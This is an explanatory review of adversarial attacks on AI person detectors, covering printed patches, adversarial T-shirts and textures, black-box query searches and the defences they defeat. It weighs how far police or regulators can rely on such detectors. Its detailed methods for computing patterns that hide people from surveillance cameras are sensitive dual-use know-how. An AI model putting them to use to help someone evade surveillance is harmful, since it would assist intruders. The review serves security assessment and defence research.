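# Adversarial Robustness of Person Detectors and the Certification of Their Reliability

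## How person detectors work and what relying on them means

A person detector is software that finds people in camera images and marks where they are. Surveillance systems use it to raise an alarm when somebody climbs a fence, and cars use it to brake for pedestrians. Most current detectors are neural networks, programs that learn the task from many example images in which people have drawn a box around each object. Detectors make mistakes in darkness and in crowds. Researchers have also shown that people can cause mistakes on purpose, with a pattern on a shirt or with changes to the video data.

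Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, define adversarial robustness as keeping outputs correct when someone with malicious intent alters the input, within stated limits on what that person can do. The definition needs these limits because no detector withstands every attack. Whether police or a regulator can rely on a detector depends on how often it errs in ordinary use, what an attacker could plausibly do to it, and what depends on its output.

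### From a video frame to an alarm

Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, describe a recent member of the YOLO family, which they call the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry. Given a frame from a camera above a yard with one man in it, the network in its conventional mode produces 8,400 candidate boxes spread over the whole image. Each candidate has four numbers that define the box and a confidence score for every kind of object the network has learned, including "person". The scores run from 0 to 1 and rank the candidates, but a score of 0.8 can be read as an 80 per cent chance that a person is there only if somebody has checked the scores against real outcomes.

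Nearly all of the 8,400 scores are close to zero. The software discards every candidate that scores below a threshold set by the manufacturer or operator. A cluster of boxes remains around the man in the yard because several neighbouring candidates fit his body. *Overload* (2023), a paper on slowing detectors down, explains that a step called non-maximum suppression treats boxes in similar positions as one object and removes the redundant ones. The usual procedure keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. In a crowd, it can delete the box around a real person who stands half behind another.

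Intersection over union measures how much two boxes overlap. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 50 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and one is shifted 10 pixels to the side of the other, they share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the value is 0.67. With a shift of 25 pixels, it falls to 0.33. Testers also use this measure to score detectors. They draw a box around each person by hand and commonly count a detection as correct if its intersection over union with that box exceeds 0.5.

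By default, YOLO26 runs without a duplicate-removal step. Training matches each real object to a single candidate, so the network learns to produce one high score per object. This mode outputs at most 300 detections per frame. Jocher and colleagues say that the older mode, which requires the extra step, is typically slightly more accurate.

A detection concerns only one frame. To follow the man across the yard, a separate program, the tracker, predicts where each known person will be in the next frame and matches the new boxes to those predictions. It opens a new track for any unmatched box and drops a track that has gone some frames without a match. Face recognition compares a face with stored faces to establish who somebody is. A person detector neither tracks people nor identifies them, and it works on people who have their backs to the camera. Findings about one kind of software do not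 carry over to another. For example, NIST (2025), the American standards institute, cites printed spectacle frames that let their wearers evade a face recognition system or pass for someone else, but that experiment has no bearing on whether a detector marks the wearer's body.

After detection, a layer of rules with no machine learning decides whether to trigger an alarm. According to the *Solution overview* from the camera maker Axis, installers choose which kinds of object count and where to place a virtual line or area, and can have a camera record when somebody stays in the area too long. ONVIF's *Analytics Service*, an industry specification for networked cameras, lists similar rules for lines, fields, loitering and counting. Small details in these rules can keep a correct detection from raising an alarm. The Axis manual defines a person's position as the position of their feet, so a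 man whose feet the software places just outside the area raises no alarm, however high the detection's confidence score.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A miss is a person who is present and whom the detector does not report. A false alarm is a report with no person behind it. Recall is the share of real people that the detector reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. An invented example shows how the threshold ties the two together. Suppose that a set of test images contains 20 people, and that a tester runs the same detector over it at three settings:

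| Threshold | People found | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 19 | 95% | 50% |

Every row uses the same network. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 finds seven more people but adds 18 false alarms. A claim such as "finds 95 per cent of people" therefore means little without the number of false alarms at the same threshold. Some testers, including the British government in its i-LIDS test, combine recall and precision into one weighted score.

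The threshold also determines how far an attacker has to lower the detector's score. If a man in a plain coat scores 0.62 and the same man in a patterned coat scores 0.45, the pattern hides him at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.3. An operator can make hiding harder by lowering the threshold, but this causes more false alarms, even when there is no attack.

A detector's measured recall also depends on whether the tester counts frames or events. A man who takes four seconds to cross a yard appears in 100 frames at 25 frames per second. A detector that misses him in 40 of them has a recall of only 60 per cent per frame, but the alarm rule may still fire, in which case the recall per event is perfect. Trackers also smooth over gaps in detection. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, cite earlier work in which an attack on the detector might have to succeed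 in more than 98 per cent of cases before it altered the tracker's results. This tolerance helps only where the misses are scattered. The misses caused by a dark coat or a printed pattern tend to come together, because the person is wearing it in every frame. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, a preprint review, conclude that frame-by-frame benchmarks alone are not a reliable guide to the robustness of a surveillance system.

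### Ordinary failures and adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an image or object deliberately built to make a detector err. For image classifiers, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem as finding the smallest change δ to an image x such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where f is the model. Detectors are harder to attack because a person who wants to go undetected must suppress every candidate box that fits his body, at every size, rather than change a single answer for the whole image. NIST makes this point and adds that a physical pattern must also keep working when the distance, angle, light or camera changes.

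Person detectors can fail without an attacker, for example at night, in rain, in a dense crowd or when a pillar blocks the view of a person. Tekeste and colleagues therefore separate research on natural variation, which assumes no adversary, from adversarial research, which looks for the worst case somebody could cause. A tester with enough footage from the right places can estimate how often ordinary failures happen. Deliberate attacks have no fixed frequency because the attacker chooses when to act. A year of footage may contain none before one happens on a night that matters. So a recall of 95 per cent on ordinary footage is no evidence of a 95 per cent chance of detecting somebody who has prepared to evade the detector.

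The two categories are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. A burglar who crawls under a blanket acts deliberately but computes nothing, and real attackers may well prefer such methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of running an optimisation. Detecting fraudulent web pages is different from detecting people, but the study still suggests that a tester who tries only sophisticated patterns could overlook simple methods.

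### The threat model: knowledge, access and goal

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Without one, "robust" and "broken" have no definite meaning.

Attacks range from white-box, in which the attacker knows the detector's internals, to black-box, in which he can at most submit images and look at the results. NIST reports that recent black-box methods against image classifiers often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker without any access to the target can build his pattern on a different detector and hope that it also works on the target, which researchers call transfer. (Guesmi and colleagues classify transfer as "grey-box", a term NIST keeps for partial knowledge.) White-box tests measure the worst case, and they cover adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs around it. They can also be realistic, because Ultralytics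 publishes the code and trained models of YOLO26, and anyone attacking a product that uses them unchanged starts with nearly complete knowledge.

Attackers have either physical or digital access. A physical attacker can change only what the camera sees. A digital attacker changes the image data after capture, which requires first getting into the camera, the network or the recorder. Digital attacks allow finer control, and researchers usually limit how much each pixel can change. A budget of 8/255, for example, means that no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. The natural limit for a printed patch is its area, within which the attacker can use any colours a printer can produce. Guesmi and colleagues consider the physical attacker more realistic because he doesn't need access to the system.

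*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) uses a threat model in which a person wears a patch to evade a surveillance system. The person knows one detector completely while designing the patch and expects it to work on unknown detectors too. The experiments displayed the patch on a flat screen to make the measurements repeatable, so they do not show whether it would work on a cotton shirt.

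An attacker may try to hide a person, invent one or overload the system. Hiding a person causes a miss, while inventing one causes a false alarm. Inventing a person is in principle easier, because a single candidate box above the threshold is enough. Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that a flood of false detections can distract the operators, which may help an intruder as much as being invisible would.

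Overload attacks exploit the step that removes duplicate boxes. In common implementations, the time this step takes grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, so an attacker who creates thousands of phantom boxes can delay the result. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) did this with a digital change that preserved the detections of real objects, which makes the attack harder to notice. The size of the delay is disputed. In one later attack that Gu and colleagues review, the number of candidate boxes rose from 101 to about 19,000, but the processing time per frame rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. A camera at 25 frames per second leaves 40 milliseconds for each frame, so a surveillance system would barely fall behind. The attack did more damage by reducing the recall of the original detections to 18 per cent.

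The same survey describes an independent re-test of four overload attacks on 15 YOLO models. The attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes of the detector. The testers also calculated from separate timing measurements that the attacks could not produce enough boxes to cause even a tenth of a second's delay when the removal step ran on a graphics processor. Systems using newer detectors without that step can still be slowed. *TrackFlood* (2026) floods the tracker behind the detector, leaving the detector's own speed unchanged. The survey reports that a budget of 8/255 lengthened total processing by at most 47 per cent and caused no missed deadlines with one common tracker. Making a system up to 13.5 times slower required a budget of 32/255, a far coarser change. Overload currently looks like a smaller worry for surveillance operators than hiding, though the evidence comes mostly from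 driving research.

### What it means to rely on a detector

Reliance on a person detector is weakest when an alert prompts a human to look. It is stronger when the output triggers an automatic action, such as braking a car or locking a gate, without human review. It is strongest when the output is used as evidence for a legal or regulatory decision, where it has to support a conclusion about one particular event, often long afterwards and against somebody who disputes it.

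A camera on a quiet fence might give one false alarm a day, while somebody climbs the fence once in a hundred days and the detector catches 95 per cent of these climbs. About one alarm in a hundred is then genuine. This is a good tool for a guard, who glances at a screen about once a day and rarely misses an intruder. With the same error rates, a system that locked the gates and called the police at every alarm would do so for nothing about 99 times in 100. The alarm would also be weak evidence, because an alarm on a given night would, by itself, leave about a 99 per cent chance that nobody was there. Precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, also depends on how often people turn up. The same detector would have much higher precision at a busy entrance, so a figure from one site does not transfer to another.

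Human review can filter out false alarms but can't catch misses, because a miss produces no alert for a guard to check. Hiding from the detector is therefore the attack that matters most in an alert system. Dela Cruz and colleagues mention that a detector may also trigger the recording. In such a system, a successful evasion leaves no footage to check later. If the camera records continuously, a court can watch the video, and the detector's output adds little.

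A detector's failure to report anyone can also be used as evidence. It is a reasonable ground for believing that a yard was empty if the people who might have been there had no reason to hide. But a burglar has the strongest motive to evade detection, so the ordinary miss rate is the wrong number to quote when the question is whether a burglar came. Few pedestrians want to be invisible to a car's emergency braking system, so ordinary failures dominate there. However, the car has to act within moments, and a false alarm makes it brake hard with traffic behind.

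### Three things called certification

Manufacturers, mathematicians and authorities mean different things when they call a system certified. A manufacturer may mean that someone ran the detector on specified footage or in specified scenes and counted the errors. The strength of that evidence depends on the sample. If a detector misses none of 300 independent events, its true miss rate under the test conditions is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If it misses none of 30, the bound is about 10 per cent. Both bounds apply to the cameras, places, light, weather and people in the test, and they apply to attacks only if the testers included them.

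A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated threat model changes a given result. Unlike a test, it covers even attacks within that model that nobody has invented yet. It does not cover attacks outside the threat model, and it does not show that the result is correct. If the detector already misses a man in the shadows, the certificate proves only that it will still miss him under those attacks. NIST counts certified techniques among the most promising answers to adversarial inputs, but lists drawbacks that include lower accuracy for some methods and heavy computation for others. It also notes that many defences in this field looked sound when they were published and were later broken by stronger attacks, which is the main reason to want a proof.

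An approval is a decision by an authority or an accredited body that a system meets a standard. It carries legal weight that a test report or theorem alone does not, since it can permit a sale or satisfy a condition of use. Its technical content depends on what the standard requires. If the standard requires a daylight test with cooperative volunteers, approval means that the detector passed that test. Tekeste and colleagues place regulation and standards on a separate level, above model robustness and system safety, and observe that such rules require somebody to check but give no direct technical assurance.

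## The printed patch of 2019: how an adversarial pattern is found

In 2019, researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven released footage of two people in front of a camera. YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time, drew a box around the person with empty hands but not around the other, who was holding a printed board about 40 centimetres square in front of the body. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) explain how they computed the pattern on the board in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. Researchers call such a pattern an adversarial patch, meaning a bounded printed or pasted image optimised to make a detector err.

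Earlier physical attacks on detectors had concentrated on stop signs. Stop signs are nearly all red octagons, and an attacker knows where on the sign a sticker will go. People differ in clothes, skin colour, size and pose, and may face towards or away from the camera. A pattern computed for one photograph of a person would probably fail on the next, so Thys and colleagues looked for a single pattern that would work on most people in a large collection of images.

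### Following the gradient

YOLOv2 divides the image into a grid of 32 by 32 pixel cells and produces five candidate boxes per cell, so a 416 by 416 pixel image gives 845 candidates. YOLOv2 gives each candidate two kinds of score, unlike YOLO26. The objectness score estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind, and the class scores estimate which kind it is.

The search started from a square of random colours. Thys and colleagues ran YOLOv2 over photographs of pedestrians and pasted the square onto the middle of every person it detected. They then ran the detector on the altered photographs and recorded the highest remaining detection score. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, so a computer can calculate how much a slight change to any one colour value in the square would raise or lower that score. The list of these sensitivities is called the gradient. The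 program shifted every colour value a little in the direction that lowered the score, left the network unchanged, and repeated the procedure with more photographs. Developers train detectors in much the same way, except that they adjust the network instead of the images.

The attack is white-box, because computing the gradient requires access to the network's internals. The detector itself marks the people, so an attacker does not need hand-drawn boxes and could use any video, including footage from the site he wants to enter. Thys and colleagues presumed that a pattern made from such footage would work better at that site, but did not test this.

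The quantity that the program tried to make small has three terms:

L = D + αN + βV

D is the detection score, and without the other two terms the search would lower only D. Thys and colleagues used the highest score in the image because the detector reports a person if even one box remains.

N measures how far the pattern's colours are from those a printer can produce. For each pixel, the program calculates the difference between its colour and the nearest one in a list of printable colours, then adds up these differences to get N. Without this term, the search could produce a vivid screen colour that comes out dull on paper, and the printed pattern would differ from the one that fooled the detector.

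V, the total variation, measures how abruptly the colours change. For each pixel, the program computes √(a² + b²), where a and b are the pixel's differences from two adjacent pixels, and V is the sum over the whole pattern. A low V means smooth patches of colour instead of fine speckle, which matters because a camera loses fine detail. If a person 1.8 metres tall fills 200 pixels of the image, a 40-centimetre board is only about 44 pixels high, and anything finer than a centimetre blurs away.

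The weights α and β set the balance between attack strength and how well the pattern prints, and Thys and colleagues chose them by trial. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, found the printability term awkward, partly because it is hard to weight well. They printed a chart of 960 colours on a shirt, photographed it and fitted a formula that predicts how each screen colour will look in print. They then used the predicted colours directly in their search.

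### Averaging over tilt, light and distance

A pattern computed on edited photographs must still work when the board tilts, a shadow falls across it or the camera adds noise. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the usual answer, Expectation over Transformation. The attacker first chooses a range T of changes that the pattern will probably undergo, such as rotations and changes in brightness. The search then maximises the average success over that range instead of the success on one perfect image. For an image classifier and a wrong answer y, this average is

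E[log P(y | t(x))], with t drawn at random from T,

where x is the altered image, t(x) is the same image after a random change, and P is the probability that the classifier gives to y. Nobody can try every possible change, so at each step the program draws a few at random and averages their gradients. Athalye and colleagues also limited how different the altered object could look from the original.

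Averaging over board positions can change which pattern a search selects. Suppose pattern A lowers a person's score to 0.05 when the board is straight but only to 0.80 when it tilts, while pattern B lowers it to 0.30 in both positions. A search that tests only straight boards would select A, but one that averages over both positions would select B, because B's average score is 0.30 and A's is 0.425. At a detection threshold of 0.4, only B hides the person when the board tilts.

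Athalye and colleagues printed a plastic turtle with a computed surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It labelled a baseball designed to pass for an espresso as an espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in ten. These tests established the method but did not show how well it would work against detectors, which are harder to attack than classifiers.

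Thys and colleagues applied the idea to their patch by having the program rotate the pattern by up to 20 degrees, resize it, alter its brightness and contrast, and add noise before each pasting. The averaging covers only the changes that researchers include, and Thys and colleagues did not include bending. To design a pattern for a T-shirt, Xu and colleagues filmed a person walking in a shirt printed with a chessboard and measured how the cloth folded. With the usual changes alone, their printed shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 37 per cent of video frames. When they added the measured folds to the search, the figure rose to 57 per cent.

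### What the 2019 test measured

For the main experiment, Thys and colleagues used the INRIA pedestrian dataset, which has 614 training images and 288 test images. They chose it because it mostly shows whole bodies, so they could place the patch consistently. They pasted the patches onto the test images digitally, with the same random changes as during the search, and counted how many people YOLOv2 still detected at a threshold of 0.4.

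| Patch on each person | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Pattern that lowers the class score | 77.58% |
| Pattern that lowers the product of both scores | 39.31% |
| Pattern that lowers the objectness score | 26.46% |

The first row is 100 per cent by construction, because Thys and colleagues took the boxes that YOLOv2 reported on the unaltered images as the correct answers. People the detector had already missed do not count, so the other figures measure how many existing detections a patch removed rather than the detector's recall in the ordinary sense.

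The noise patch shows how much of the loss comes from covering part of the body. It removed about 13 detections in 100, while the best pattern removed about 74, so the computed design accounts for some 61 of those 74. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) found a larger effect of covering alone in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*. A plain white patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds, from 100 to about 70 per cent. A test that compares a patched person only with an unpatched one would attribute this loss to the pattern too.

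The pattern that lowered only the class score did little better than noise. It tended to make the detector report a different object in the person's place. One pattern found by lowering the product of the class and objectness scores looked like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. Thys and colleagues expected such a pattern to work less well on detectors trained without a teddy bear class. Lowering the objectness score instead removes the box, whatever its label.

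Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, later found the opposite ranking, with lowering the product of both scores working better than lowering objectness alone. They searched without gradients, used other detectors and added up the scores of all detected people instead of taking the highest. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement. Objectness was the best target in the 2019 experiment, but it may not be in general.

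### The printed board in front of a camera

Thys and colleagues gave no numerical results for the printed board. They published still images and a video, and wrote that the patch seemed to work quite well and that holding it in the right position seemed to be quite important. Their footage shows that the effect can survive printing and filming, but not how often it does, at what distances or for how many people.

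Xu and colleagues later ran the published method on their own training videos, printed the resulting patch on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in only 18 per cent of frames, even though the detection threshold was 0.7, a high setting that favours the attacker. The T-shirt put the patch at a disadvantage, however, because the method was designed for rigid cardboard rather than cloth.

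Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DePatch*, came closer to the original set-up. They printed the 2019 pattern as a poster, fixed it to the front of a T-shirt and took 108 frames of three people under each of eight conditions. The attack succeeded in 59 per cent of frames at 3 metres, 12 per cent at 1.5 metres and none at 4.5 metres. The average over all eight conditions was 13 per cent. Even this may overstate the patch's effect, because Cheng and colleagues also counted a frame as a success when the detector reported a person but put the box in the wrong place.

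An intruder who walks towards a camera passes through all of these distances. Even at the distance where the board worked best, the detector still reported him in roughly four frames out of ten, so an alarm that needs only a few detections would probably go off. On these measurements, the 2019 board would have been a poor tool for a burglar. Police could not have relied on this weakness, because it came from how the researchers had searched for the pattern, and later searches removed much of it.

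### Why a hand over the patch could defeat it

When the wearer covered part of the 2019 poster with one hand, its success rate fell to 2 per cent. With both hands, it fell to zero. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to what they call self-coupling. The earlier searches adjusted all parts of a pattern together and always tested it whole, so the effect could depend on the exact combination of parts, and covering one corner could destroy it.

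They tested the idea first on the INRIA images. The program applied the usual random changes to each patch and masked part of it, and the figures give the average precision of YOLOv2, where a lower number means a stronger attack:

| Patch | Nothing masked | 10% masked | 20% masked | 30% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 2019 pattern | 33 | 51 | 60 | 75 |
| DePatch | 20 | 22 | 28 | 46 |

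To make the new pattern, Cheng and colleagues divided it into blocks and deleted some at random in every round of the search. The person's own clothes showed through the gaps, and the remaining blocks had to lower the score by themselves. The program also kept moving the borders between blocks so that no group of pixels always stayed together.

When Cheng and colleagues replaced self-coupling with random erasing, an older technique that blanks out rectangles of random size and shape, average precision with 30 per cent masked was 53. Most of the gain over the 2019 pattern therefore came from covering parts of the patch during the search at all. Damage looks like one more change to average over, along with tilt and brightness, but the 2019 search left it out. How the parts are removed still matters, since removing blocks in a regular grid made the patch slightly worse than removing none.

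On a printed poster, DePatch succeeded in 83 per cent of frames at 4.5 metres and in 81 per cent when the wearer covered part of it with both hands. Outdoors the figure was 57 per cent. Cheng and colleagues concede that their pattern sometimes makes the detector draw a person's box in the wrong position. They count this as a success, but a guard would still receive an alarm if the misplaced box fell inside the watched area. The researchers also tested the posters on YOLOv2, the detector for which they had computed the pattern, so the figures apply to an attacker with full knowledge of an old detector. Even so, the results show that operators cannot assume that a bag strap or a folded arm will spoil every patch.

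### Patterns that look like pictures

People also notice the 2019 pattern, which is another drawback for an intruder. When Hu and colleagues asked 24 participants which of several patches looked natural, 8 per cent chose the 2019 design. The researchers' own method searches among pictures instead of all possible arrangements of pixels. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a program trained on real photographs to turn a list of numbers into a realistic image. One of their generators takes 120 numbers. The search still follows the gradient, but it changes these numbers and the generator draws the patch from them, so every candidate looks more or less like, say, a dog.

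Two of the resulting patches received 67 and 75 per cent of the votes for naturalness, but they were weaker as attacks. Hu and colleagues' patch for YOLOv2 lowered the detector's average precision to 12 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the 2019 pattern. Hu and colleagues think this trade-off is unavoidable. A detector learns from many thousands of ordinary images to disregard ordinary variation, so the more a patch resembles an ordinary picture, the less effect it should have. Their method lets the user choose the balance by limiting how far the 120 numbers can differ from the values on which the generator was trained.

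Size matters as well. When Hu and colleagues halved the patch relative to the person, from 0.2 to 0.1 on their scale, average precision for a small detector called YOLOv4-tiny rose from 17 to 75 per cent. A small logo on a jacket is therefore much less of a threat than a print across the chest. (Later designs cover the whole garment.)

Hu and colleagues also printed a patch on a T-shirt and filmed its wearer about 2 metres from the camera, next to a companion in an ordinary shirt. YOLOv4-tiny detected the companion in every frame, but detected the wearer in 24 per cent of frames in a laboratory and 43 per cent on a lawn. This is better evidence than the 2019 footage because it includes a control and counts detections, though it tests one pattern at one distance, against the detector used to compute that pattern.

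Limiting the search to images a generator can produce makes it harder to prepare a patch for tilt and blur. Hu and colleagues tested patches under all their simulated changes, and including those changes in the search lowered average precision only from 63 to 60 per cent. They suspect that the generator's range of images is too narrow to contain a pattern that survives all the changes. This fits an observation by Athalye and colleagues that an object needed larger alterations to withstand a wider range of changes.

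Researchers have since found other ways to make patches inconspicuous. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, a newer type of image generator. In *MVPatch*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) add a term to the objective that keeps the patch similar to a chosen picture, so they don't need a generator. They describe a hypothetical intruder carrying a patch that looks like a Van Gogh painting.

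### Searching without the detector's internals

All the searches so far need the detector's internals, which the maker of a commercial product may keep secret. An attacker without them can design the patch against another detector, called a substitute model, and rely on it to work on the target too. Lapid and colleagues object that a good substitute requires knowledge of the target's design and training data, and that training one is expensive. This is true if the attacker wants a close copy of the target, but another option is to download several published detectors and design one patch against all of them.

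Zhou and colleagues search for a pattern that lowers the scores of several detectors at once. They reason that a pattern that works on many known detectors is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. Even among the known detectors, strengthening the attack on one can weaken it on another. When Xu and colleagues optimised for the average over YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, their digital attack succeeded in 60 per cent of frames on the first and 32 per cent on the second. When they optimised for whichever detector was harder to fool, the figures were 53 and 47 per cent. Success on an unknown detector varies widely, and Thys and colleagues acknowledged that their patches did not transfer well to very different designs such as Faster R-CNN.

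An attacker who can submit images to the target and read its scores does not need a substitute model. Lapid and colleagues start with one list of input numbers for a GAN's generator and randomly create many slightly different versions. The generator draws a patch from each version, the program pastes the patches onto photographs, and the detector returns its scores. The program then moves the list towards the versions that lowered the scores most. Over many rounds, this approximates the gradient without access to the detector's internals. The GAN keeps the search manageable, because a patch of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, too many to explore by trial.

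With a budget of 110,000 queries, this method lowered the average precision of the detector YOLOv5s from 94 to 29 per cent. The best of the other black-box methods that Lapid and colleagues tried lowered it only to 54 per cent, while the 2019 method, which has access to the gradient, lowered it to 26. On L-DETR, which has a different internal design called a transformer, the black-box search lowered average precision to 57 per cent and the 2019 method only to 86. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the L-DETR result probably reflects the default settings that Lapid and colleagues used for the 2019 method. It is not evidence that L-DETR resists white-box attacks. All of these tests were digital.

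A budget of 110,000 queries is also far above the roughly 1,000 that can suffice against image classifiers. A person standing in front of a fence camera could never show it that many patterns, and would not see the confidence scores. He could, however, buy the same product and run the search at home if it accepts image files and shows its scores. Lapid and colleagues point out that many online recognition services return scores. Hiding them makes the search harder but may not stop it, because *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) describes a search that uses only the predicted labels.

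More recent work tries to use fewer queries. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents a search that chooses a patch's position, colours and size together, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. The search uses confidence scores and has a fixed query limit. Its physical test covered several distances and angles, but the patch was on a bottle, so the test did not show how a person walking or folding their arms would affect the patch.

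## Adversarial clothing against visible and infrared cameras

A rigid board keeps its pattern flat and facing the camera, but a shirt folds, an arm or a bag can hide part of the print, and the pattern goes out of view when the wearer turns. The adversarial T-shirt of Xu and colleagues accounted for folds by including measured cloth deformation in the search for a pattern. The pattern still covered only the chest, so it did not hide the wearer from a detector when seen from the side or from behind.

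### From a patch to a whole garment

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, measured how much less effective a patch becomes when its wearer turns. (They work at Tsinghua University and are not the group behind the natural-looking patches described earlier.) From an angle, the camera sees only a strip of the patch, which has little effect. Repeating the patch all over the cloth does not solve this, because the camera then sees parts of several copies and perhaps no complete one. On the INRIA images, the whole 2019 patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision from 100 to 35 per cent, while pieces cut at random from a repeated pattern of the same patch lowered it only to 83.

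Hu and colleagues wanted a texture from which any piece would fool the detector. They first trained a generator to produce a patch τ with a probability proportional to e^(−U(τ)), where U is low if the patch has smooth colours and gets low confidence scores from the detector. The generator applies the same local operations at every position, so the cloth can be any size and no position on it is special. They then searched for the best small tile to repeat. The search treated the tile's left edge as joined to its right edge and its top as joined to its bottom, so it also covered pieces that straddle two copies. Random pieces of the finished texture lowered average precision to 36 per cent, almost as far as the complete 2019 patch did.

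For the physical test, a tailor made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed cloth. Three people turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. Averaged over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 89 per cent of frames for the dress, 77 per cent for the T-shirt and 29 per cent for the skirt. With random colours, it missed the wearer in 9 per cent. The clothes worked almost perfectly from the front and back but less well from the side, where less cloth faces the camera. They also became less effective with distance, and 2 metres is very close for a surveillance camera. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a texture computed for one detector did not transfer very well to others.

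In 2023, members of the same laboratory moved the search onto a three-dimensional model of a clothed person. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program renders the model from many directions, bends the simulated cloth, places the figure in front of different backgrounds and adjusts the texture to lower the detector's scores. The program averages over viewing angles, as the flat-patch method did over tilt and brightness. The 2023 version also forced the texture to resemble ordinary camouflage.

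Zhang and colleagues reused the rendering method without the camouflage requirement, since they did not need the clothes to look natural. Real bodies differ in shape, so a printed pattern never sits exactly where the computer model placed it. To account for this, their program shifted the texture by a random amount in every round of the search.

### How defences look for a patch

By 2025, researchers had proposed many defences against patches, and Zhang and colleagues chose nine of them. Most rely on the patch being a small, abnormal region on an otherwise normal person.

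Five of the nine try to find that region and erase or weaken it before the image reaches the detector. LGS dampens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. IDBD and Jedi slide a small window across the image and measure entropy, which is high when the pixel values inside the window are hard to predict, as they are in a typical adversarial pattern but not in a plain coat. Jedi then fills the suspicious area with a plausible guess at what lies behind it. SAC and NAPGuard instead use a second neural network trained on examples to recognise patches.

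Filters work inside the detector. Its neural network represents each location in an image as a list of numbers, and these numbers tend to be unusually large where there is a patch. FNC limits the overall magnitude of every list. APE first uses the unusually large values to locate a suspicious region, then limits magnitudes only there.

Other defences rely on training. In adversarial training, developers add attacked images to the training set so that the detector learns to handle them. The version that Zhang and colleagues tested was trained only on faint changes to whole images, with a budget of 4/255, and not on patches. UDF adds a frame to the image. Its developers optimise the frame against attacking patches, much as an attacker optimises a patch.

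In *Adversarial YOLO*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) trained YOLOv2 to detect patches as a class of object, alongside people. Their detector, Ad-YOLO, can draw one box around a man and another around the pattern on his chest. This is useful to a guard, because someone wearing such a pattern is worth checking. To get varied examples, they computed 200 patches with the 2019 method, some against the original detector and some against three retrained versions. They used 160 for training and 40 for testing.

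The change lowered average precision for people without patches only from 88 to 87 per cent. When Ji and colleagues computed new patches against Ad-YOLO itself, its average precision was still 80 per cent. The same kind of attack reduced ordinary YOLOv2 to 34 per cent, while three detectors with conventional adversarial training on patches scored between 56 and 62 per cent.

However, the attack may have been weaker than it looks because it used the 2019 objective of lowering the objectness score. Ad-YOLO treats the patch as an object, so the search had to hide both the patch and the person. An attacker who did not mind the patch being detected could lower only the "person" score, which would probably be easier. The physical evidence for Ad-YOLO consists of pictures from two scenes, with small patches on people's chests. Zhang and colleagues did not test Ad-YOLO, although NAPGuard also depends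 on having learned what patches look like.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

Zhang and colleagues first tested how patch size affects the FNC defence on the detector Faster R-CNN. In the 2019 method, the patch's edge is a fifth of the diagonal of the person's box, or about 40 centimetres if the diagonal is 2 metres. At that size, FNC kept average precision above 53 per cent against every patch they tried, compared with 37 per cent for the undefended detector. They then enlarged the edge by half, to about 60 centimetres in this example, and computed the patch against the defended detector. FNC no longer gave any significant advantage. The pattern had the same number of pixels at every size, so the larger patch's gain did not come from finer detail.

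Few people could carry a board of that size without attracting attention, but a shirt and trousers cover even more of the body. In the digital test, Zhang and colleagues dressed their computer model in adversarial clothes and ran all nine defences on Faster R-CNN and on a second detector, FCOS. Average precision fell below 7 per cent for every combination of defence and detector. Clothes computed without regard to the defence were enough to achieve this against seven of the defences, while FNC and adversarial training required clothes computed specifically against them.

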